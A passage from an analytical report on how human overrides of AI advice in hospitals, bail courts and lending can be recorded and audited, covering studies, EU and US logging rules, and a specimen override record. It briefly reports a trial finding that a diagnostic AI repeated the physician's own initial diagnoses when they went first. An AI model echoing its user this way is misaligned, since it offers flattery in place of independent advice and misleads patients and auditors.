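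The evidence from real patients is weak. Stensrud and colleagues studied prompt admission to intensive care using data on 13,011 patients, resampled from a study of UK hospitals. About 86% of the patients survived for seven days. The researchers estimated that 93% would have survived under the best rule based on three facts in the patient's file, and 97% if the rule also used the doctor's decision. But the 95% confidence intervals were 40–100% and 77–100%, so neither rule clearly beat the doctors. They also had to treat each actual admission decision as the doctor's intention, though some patients may have waited only because no bed was free.

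The guarantee can also fail if people change their answers once they know that the AI will use them. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, add that people have little reason to think carefully about a decision the AI can overrule, especially if it has repeatedly overruled them. For a series of decisions, they propose letting the person decide until it becomes better to switch to an algorithm. For chronic back pain, a doctor might choose the first treatment and the algorithm the next one three months later.

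Their example builds on a trial of 630 patients that didn't record what the physicians would have recommended, so the trial alone can't identify the best point to switch. Careless answers should be less of a problem where the person has the final say, because they can keep their provisional decision as the final one.

### The cost of asking first

Committing to an answer can affect what people decide after they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first, then revised about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who had committed first agreed with it 65% of the time, and the others 71%.

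Whether it helps to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice depends on how good the advice is. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, radiologists who committed first were slightly less accurate than the others when the AI was right (94% versus 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% versus 62%). Overall accuracy was 90% for those who committed first and 91% for the others, but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

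Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may have a larger drawback, which is that some of their decisions get worse. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with an AI. Overall scores were similar whether the physician or the AI went first, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

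Physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions. All six were in the group meant to answer first, so leaving them out may have made the groups less alike. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time.

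Everett and colleagues also found that the AI tended to repeat what it had been told. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital should therefore store the AI's advice before the AI receives the physician's provisional decision. Otherwise, it may count the AI's repetition of the physician's view as independent agreement.

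At 92 extra seconds per request, asking for a provisional decision in a random tenth of cases would take about 26 hours of staff time per 10,000 cases, compared with about 256 hours for asking every time. The hospital could also compare final decisions in cases where it did and didn't ask, to see whether asking changes them.

The record should also include how confident the person is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 27 participants in which people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. An auditor could use recorded confidence to check whether people are right more often when they feel sure about overriding the AI.

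Patients may also prefer doctors to decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of diagnostic AI unless the doctor had already made an independent assessment.

### Can we trust the reasons people give?

Many alert systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override an alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examines whether one of the listed reasons, "Inaccurate warning", can identify bad alerts. Staff in six intensive care units overrode 26,501 alerts in five months and chose this reason for 268 of them, or 1%. Two reviewers checked the 93 of these that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions.

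| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The stated reason for overriding was usually sound for allergies, most often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. It was never sound for drug interactions, though staff and reviewers may have meant different things by "inaccurate". The reviewers called an override inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. Staff may have meant that the risk was acceptable because they were watching the patient closely.

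These results can't show how much knowing the reason helps in judging an override. The researchers didn't review overrides with other reasons, and if 66% of those were also appropriate, knowing the reason wouldn't help. Only 22 of the 493 people who overrode alerts ever chose "Inaccurate warning", so the results may reflect the habits of a few people. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the overrides harmed patients.

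The menu lost information because staff who chose a listed reason couldn't add a comment. Even useful reasons led to few repairs. Staff corrected only one of the allergy records behind the 48 allergy alerts.

A reason is therefore more useful for deciding what an auditor should check than for proving that an override was right. "Patient took this drug in May without a reaction" is more useful than "Benefit outweighs risk", because an auditor can verify it. Asking people how much the AI influenced them is no substitute for recording their decisions before and after the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that attitudes can change without a matching change in behaviour.

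### A framework for learning from overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using doctors' overrides to improve the AI. Under its framework, a doctor can accept, modify or reject each recommendation. The software stores the response along with the patient's condition, the doctor's identity, the organisation's payment arrangements, the action taken and the later outcome. A modification is especially informative because it suggests that the advice was nearly right and shows what the doctor preferred.

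The framework divides overrides into five categories.

| Category | Why the doctor overrides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The doctor has private information | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, and the file doesn't show it |
| Judgment | The doctor has the same facts but disagrees | An experienced doctor thinks a blood result makes the drug unsafe |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week |
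| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | The doctor lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug |

Software, not the doctor, would choose these labels, inferring them from evidence such as what the doctor did instead, how colleagues respond to similar advice, and any reason the doctor gave.

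The capability category matters because people may reject good advice that is hard to carry out. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject advice to start a heart failure drug because they aren't sure how to manage it, and refer their patients to a cardiologist instead. An AI that learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug, even though the doctors needed help prescribing it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Once the AI stops giving the advice, no one can accept or override it, so the mistake may never be discovered. The researchers recommend occasionally testing advice the AI has stopped giving.

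Singh and colleagues' main remedy is to give more weight to overrides by more capable doctors. But the system would estimate capability from how well it can predict a doctor's decisions. A doctor who often acts on facts outside the file is hard to predict, so the system could treat some of the best overrides as signs of low skill. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is partly circular and propose checking the AI against patients' outcomes. They accept that this check requires causal methods, so it still faces the problem of the missing counterfactual outcome.

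The paper proposes a framework but reports no results. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, developed it from work on a single platform and say tests are under way. Their figure of 400 to 600 recommendations per clinician per week is illustrative. Their basic record has no place for a provisional decision or an assignment probability, so it couldn't be used to measure how the advice changed decisions. But they sensibly warn that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation would be too much for a busy clinic, which is another reason to ask for provisional decisions in only a sample of cases.

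### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented patient with an irregular heartbeat. Software fills in most of it, and the doctor enters only the provisional decision, confidence, final action and reason. The final action looks like a small change to the dose, but the provisional decision shows that the doctor would have withheld the drug.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Patient 4821, 9 March 2026 |
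| Decision-maker | Doctor 17, next on the rota |
| Model and inputs | Version 3.2; copy of the patient's file saved at 10:00 |
| Score and threshold | 4% risk of a stroke within a year without a blood thinner; the AI recommends the drug above 2% |
| Recommendation | Start a blood thinner at the standard dose; stored at 10:01 |
| Provisional decision | No blood thinner, 80% confident; entered at 10:04 (software asks in a random 10% of cases) |
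| Advice shown? | Yes, at 10:05 (software shows it in a random 80% of cases); doctor viewed it for 40 seconds; screen image saved |
| Final action | Modified: half the standard dose, prescribed at 10:08 |
| Reason | Not in the file: "Patient fell twice last month" |
| Second review | No (software selects a random 5% of overrides) |
| Outcome at 90 days | No stroke, one minor bleed; routine phone call on 7 June 2026 |
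| Outcome at one year | Call due on 9 March 2027 |

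## What can an oversight body learn from the disagreements it sees?

A hospital that kept records like the one above would do far more than the law requires. Most oversight bodies, such as regulators, court administrators and hospital safety committees, have much less information to work with.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for assessing borrowers and job applicants, along with many medical devices. Articles 12, 14 and 26 are the most relevant to overrides.

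Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system. But the article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The system's design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

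Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the AI. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcing the rules.

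Even once they apply, the three articles won't give an auditor enough to judge overrides. They require that people be able to override the AI, but they don't require anyone to record when that happens. Deployers also don't have to record outcomes or how each case reached the person who decided it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The Dane County trial followed defendants for two years, so a court that deleted its logs after six months could no longer match many outcomes to the advice.

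Other parts of the Act require the AI's provider to collect data on its performance and report serious incidents. The performance data could include outcomes, but incident reports cover only harm that somebody notices. If a bank refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid, no one will file a report.

### What US rules require of health software

In the United States, the nearest thing to a legal requirement for override records is a certification standard for health-record software, set by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

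ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires certified software to let selected users export clinicians' feedback on its advice. The export must include the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location.

In October 2026, ONC issued a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that cuts back the standard. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to show users what data trained a predictive tool or who paid for it, and no longer have to manage the tool's risks as a condition of certification. Pennic doesn't list the feedback export among the removed requirements, and ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had marked the decision-support requirements for revision, not removal. The export requirement therefore appears to still stand.

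However, it is of limited use for judging AI. As adopted, it covers advice based on published evidence, such as a reminder drawn from a clinical guideline, but not predictive models such as a sepsis score. The required fields also don't identify the patient, so a hospital that exported only those fields couldn't link a rejected alert to what happened next.

| Needed to judge overrides | EU Articles 12, 14 and 26 | US feedback export |
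|---|---|---|
| What the AI advised | Not specified | The intervention |
| What the person did | Not specified | Required |
| Who decided | Only for remote biometric identification | Required |
| What the person would have done without the advice | Not required | Not required |
| How the case reached that person | Not required | Not required |
| What happened afterwards | Not required | Not required |

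An organisation can still ask for more than the law requires. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on HTI-5, suggests that hospitals write the disclosure requirements that end on 28 December into their purchase contracts and request the same information with every model update. It also recommends that they keep their own records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. To learn whether the overrides were right, hospitals would also need to record outcomes and how cases were assigned.

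### Equal rates, opposite results

The override rate is the easiest figure to get from a log, but it doesn't measure the quality of the overrides. Suppose two agencies use equally accurate tools, and we somehow know the right decision in every case.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides in which the person was right | 70 | 30 |
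| Overrides in which the AI was right | 30 | 70 |
| Errors if everyone had followed the AI | 150 | 150 |
| Actual errors | 110 | 190 |

Both agencies overrode 10% of recommendations, but Agency A's overrides prevented 40 errors, while Agency B's added 40. A regulator comparing their logs would see no difference, because the logs contain only the first two rows of the table. Agency B's staff also accepted 120 bad recommendations, compared with 80 at Agency A, and a regulator who reviewed only overrides would miss those too.

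A very high override rate is also hard to interpret. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinician review. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

It is reasonable to suspect that the AI may have been obstructing patients who needed care, because the companies that supply it earn part of what Medicare saves from denials. But a tool designed to approve only the clearest requests and refer the rest to a clinician could produce the same figures. To find out whether the clinicians were right, we'd need to know how the patients would have fared with and without the treatment.

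A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous, as with the radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time.

### When people manage the rate

An override rate becomes even less informative when staff know someone is watching it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, pretrial officers run a risk assessment tool and report its recommendation to the judge. They can replace that recommendation with their own if they explain why in writing, but under state guidelines they shouldn't do so in more than 15% of cases.

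Officers had ways around the limit. Some left the tool's recommendation in place but argued against it in a note. Another admitted that when a case was near the cutoff, they would go back and change the defendant's employment status or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. The definitions were loose enough to allow this. One officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30.

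Suppose an officer disagrees with 200 of 1,000 recommendations, formally overrides 150, and adjusts the inputs in the other 50 until the tool agrees. The log then shows an override rate of 15% and records the 50 hidden overrides as agreement. An analyst who reweights these records will credit the tool with the outcomes of 50 decisions it originally advised against. The software could prevent this by saving each earlier version of the inputs and the advice it produced.

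Banning overrides may make them harder to see. Riley found that staff with no formal way to override the tool influenced the judge in other ways. In one place, supervisors added their own written account of the defendant to the judge's papers.

### Scores for individual people

An oversight body that scores each person on results instead may still be unable to tell who is good at overriding. Angelova and colleagues had more than three years of cases, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones.

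Suppose 60 judges are equally good, and each releases 500 defendants who all have a 15% risk of misconduct. The best record will show a misconduct rate of about 11% and the worst about 19%, by luck alone. A league table would make the judge with the worst record look dangerous. If the court sent that judge for training, the rate would probably return to about 15% the next year, and the training would seem to have worked.

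Scoring bail judges on visible failures would also encourage them to jail more people, since only their lenient overrides can visibly go wrong.

An individual's record can still help an oversight body decide which cases to examine. For example, if one doctor rejects every alert about a particular drug, a reviewer could ask why. The doctor may know something about the drug, or may have misunderstood the alert.

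### Does scrutiny help?

Judicial elections offer some evidence on whether public pressure makes people use advice better. Judges facing re-election are more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards and that pretrial misconduct changed little. They conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

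Judges overrode the algorithm less often before each election, which would have looked like an improvement to a regulator who tracked only override rates. It seems more likely that they wanted to avoid blame for a crime during the campaign than that they had learned the algorithm was right about high-risk defendants. If they had learned that, they would presumably have kept following it after the vote. The small change in misconduct could mean that most of the extra people jailed would have behaved well, or that there were too few of them to affect the overall rate.

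Voters in a competitive election are an unusual audience, and an oversight body with access to case files could judge decisions better than they do. But if it investigates only the releases that end in a crime, it will create much the same pressure. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including harsh overrides and accepted advice, would give people less reason to be overly cautious.

### Can people learn from their own cases?

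The AI Act relies on the people overseeing a system to notice when it is wrong. They might get better at this as they see how their cases turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn this way.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on everyone. The physicians chose whether to give the drug to each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The drug worked in one experiment and did nothing in the other.

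| | Useful drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

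The physicians generally believed the labels in both experiments. They also thought the useless drug worked. In the experiment with the useful drug, the researchers measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and found that these made no significant difference to how often physicians gave the drug.

Acting on a false label can make it look true. With the useful drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second. This gap would seem to confirm the AI's labels, but it would arise only because physicians treated more of the first group. Unequal treatment can't explain the results for the useless drug, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered whatever the physician did.

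Each physician also had little evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients do without the drug. A physician could have compared recovery among treated patients in the two groups, but chance alone could easily have produced a 20-point gap. Someone who pooled all 105 physicians' cases could have measured this gap to within about 3 points and found that the labels were worthless.

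A lack of evidence doesn't fully explain the mistake. Chance alone would have led some physicians to rate the useless drug too high and others to rate it as harmful, but the average rating was far above zero. Most of them seem to have trusted the AI from the start and seen nothing that changed their minds.

That trust may have been reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and that doctors learn to rely on established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. The participants also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. The researchers therefore advise caution in applying the results to real hospitals, where doctors know much more about their patients.

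Doctors in practice usually get worse feedback than these physicians, who saw a clear result for every patient within seconds. A hospital doctor may never hear what happened. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on its staff to discover an AI's mistakes through experience. It needs to pool their cases, compare patients who received different decisions, and tell the staff what it finds.

### Fear of blame

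Pooling only works if people record what they think, and they may have good reasons not to. A pretrial officer told Riley that even when the tool advised release, they would recommend against bail for someone charged with rape, in case the person went on to rape someone. The officer preferred to leave the risk to the judge: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me."

The recommendation that reached the judge in such a case would partly reflect the officer's fear of blame, and an analyst might mistake the effect of that fear for private information about the defendant. After prosecutors seemed to blame officers for what the tool had advised, another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and didn't reflect the staff's opinions.

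Staff may also worry about their jobs, which gives them a reason to agree with the tool on paper. One officer overrode the tool so often that the state questioned him. He was never punished, but he knew that someone reviewed his "compliance rate" from time to time.

More detailed records could make these fears worse. Suppose a doctor writes that they are 80% sure a patient doesn't need a blood thinner, then follows the AI's advice to prescribe it. If the patient has a serious bleed, a lawyer could use the note to argue that the doctor knew better. The doctor would have been safer entering whatever the AI was likely to say.

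Protected reporting is one possible answer. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A 2005 US law similarly keeps some patient-safety reports out of lawsuits, though it doesn't protect the patient's medical record.

Only part of an override record should be protected. A defendant or patient may need to see the final decision and the reason for it to challenge them, so those should stay open. The provisional decision and the person's confidence are mainly useful for research. An independent unit could hold them, replace names with codes, and give managers only group results. The protection should also cover people who follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, they may hide the doubts that would reveal the AI's mistakes. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate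 harm or falsified inputs.

There seems to be no published test of whether this would make people record overrides more honestly. An oversight body could run one by offering the protection to a random half of its clinics. If people there recorded more disagreement with the AI in their provisional decisions than people at the other clinics did, people had probably been hiding some of their disagreement out of fear.

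### What each kind of evidence can justify

What an oversight body can reasonably do about overrides depends on the evidence it has.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Action it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Where and how often do people reject the advice, and what reasons do they give? | Repair the software or its data; send cases for review |
| Logs with outcomes and known assignment | Do people who override more get better or worse results with similar cases? | Give guidance or training; start a trial |
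| Randomization | Does showing the advice, or letting overrides stand, change results? | Keep, change or withdraw the advice or the power to override, in cases like those tested |

Suppose a large hospital group uses an AI that makes 50,000 recommendations a year about blood thinners, and doctors override 8,000 of them (16%).

From the logs alone, the group learns that 1,500 of the overrides mention a recent fall, which the AI doesn't take into account. The group should ask the developer to test whether adding recent falls as an input improves the predictions. It can't conclude that those overrides were right, and it has no grounds for setting a limit on overrides.

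If the group also records outcomes and assigns patients to doctors by rota, it can compare doctors. Suppose half the doctors override 24% of recommendations, and 6% of their patients have a stroke or a serious bleed within a year. The other half override 8%, and 5% of their patients do. Sixteen more overrides per 100 patients are associated with one more bad outcome, or about six more bad outcomes per 100 extra overrides.

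If patients of doctors who override often have more strokes and bleeds, that would be a good reason to show those doctors the results and discuss which overrides they might drop. It wouldn't justify disciplining anyone, because doctors who override often may also be worse at something else, such as arranging follow-up appointments, and that could account for the extra strokes and bleeds.

To separate the two explanations, the group could randomize what happens after an override. Suppose that over two years it sends a random half of 16,000 overrides to a second doctor, who makes the final decision. Of the patients whose first doctor's override stood, 10% have a stroke or a serious bleed, compared with 8.6% of those whose cases went to a second doctor. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. A smaller hospital would take much longer to collect that many overrides.

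The second doctors reversed 40% of the overrides, so they prevented about 3.5 bad outcomes for every 100 reversals. The group could now justify sending every override of this kind to a second doctor, if it has enough staff. It couldn't justify making the AI's advice final, because the second doctors let 60% of the overrides stand and the trial didn't test following the AI's advice in those cases.
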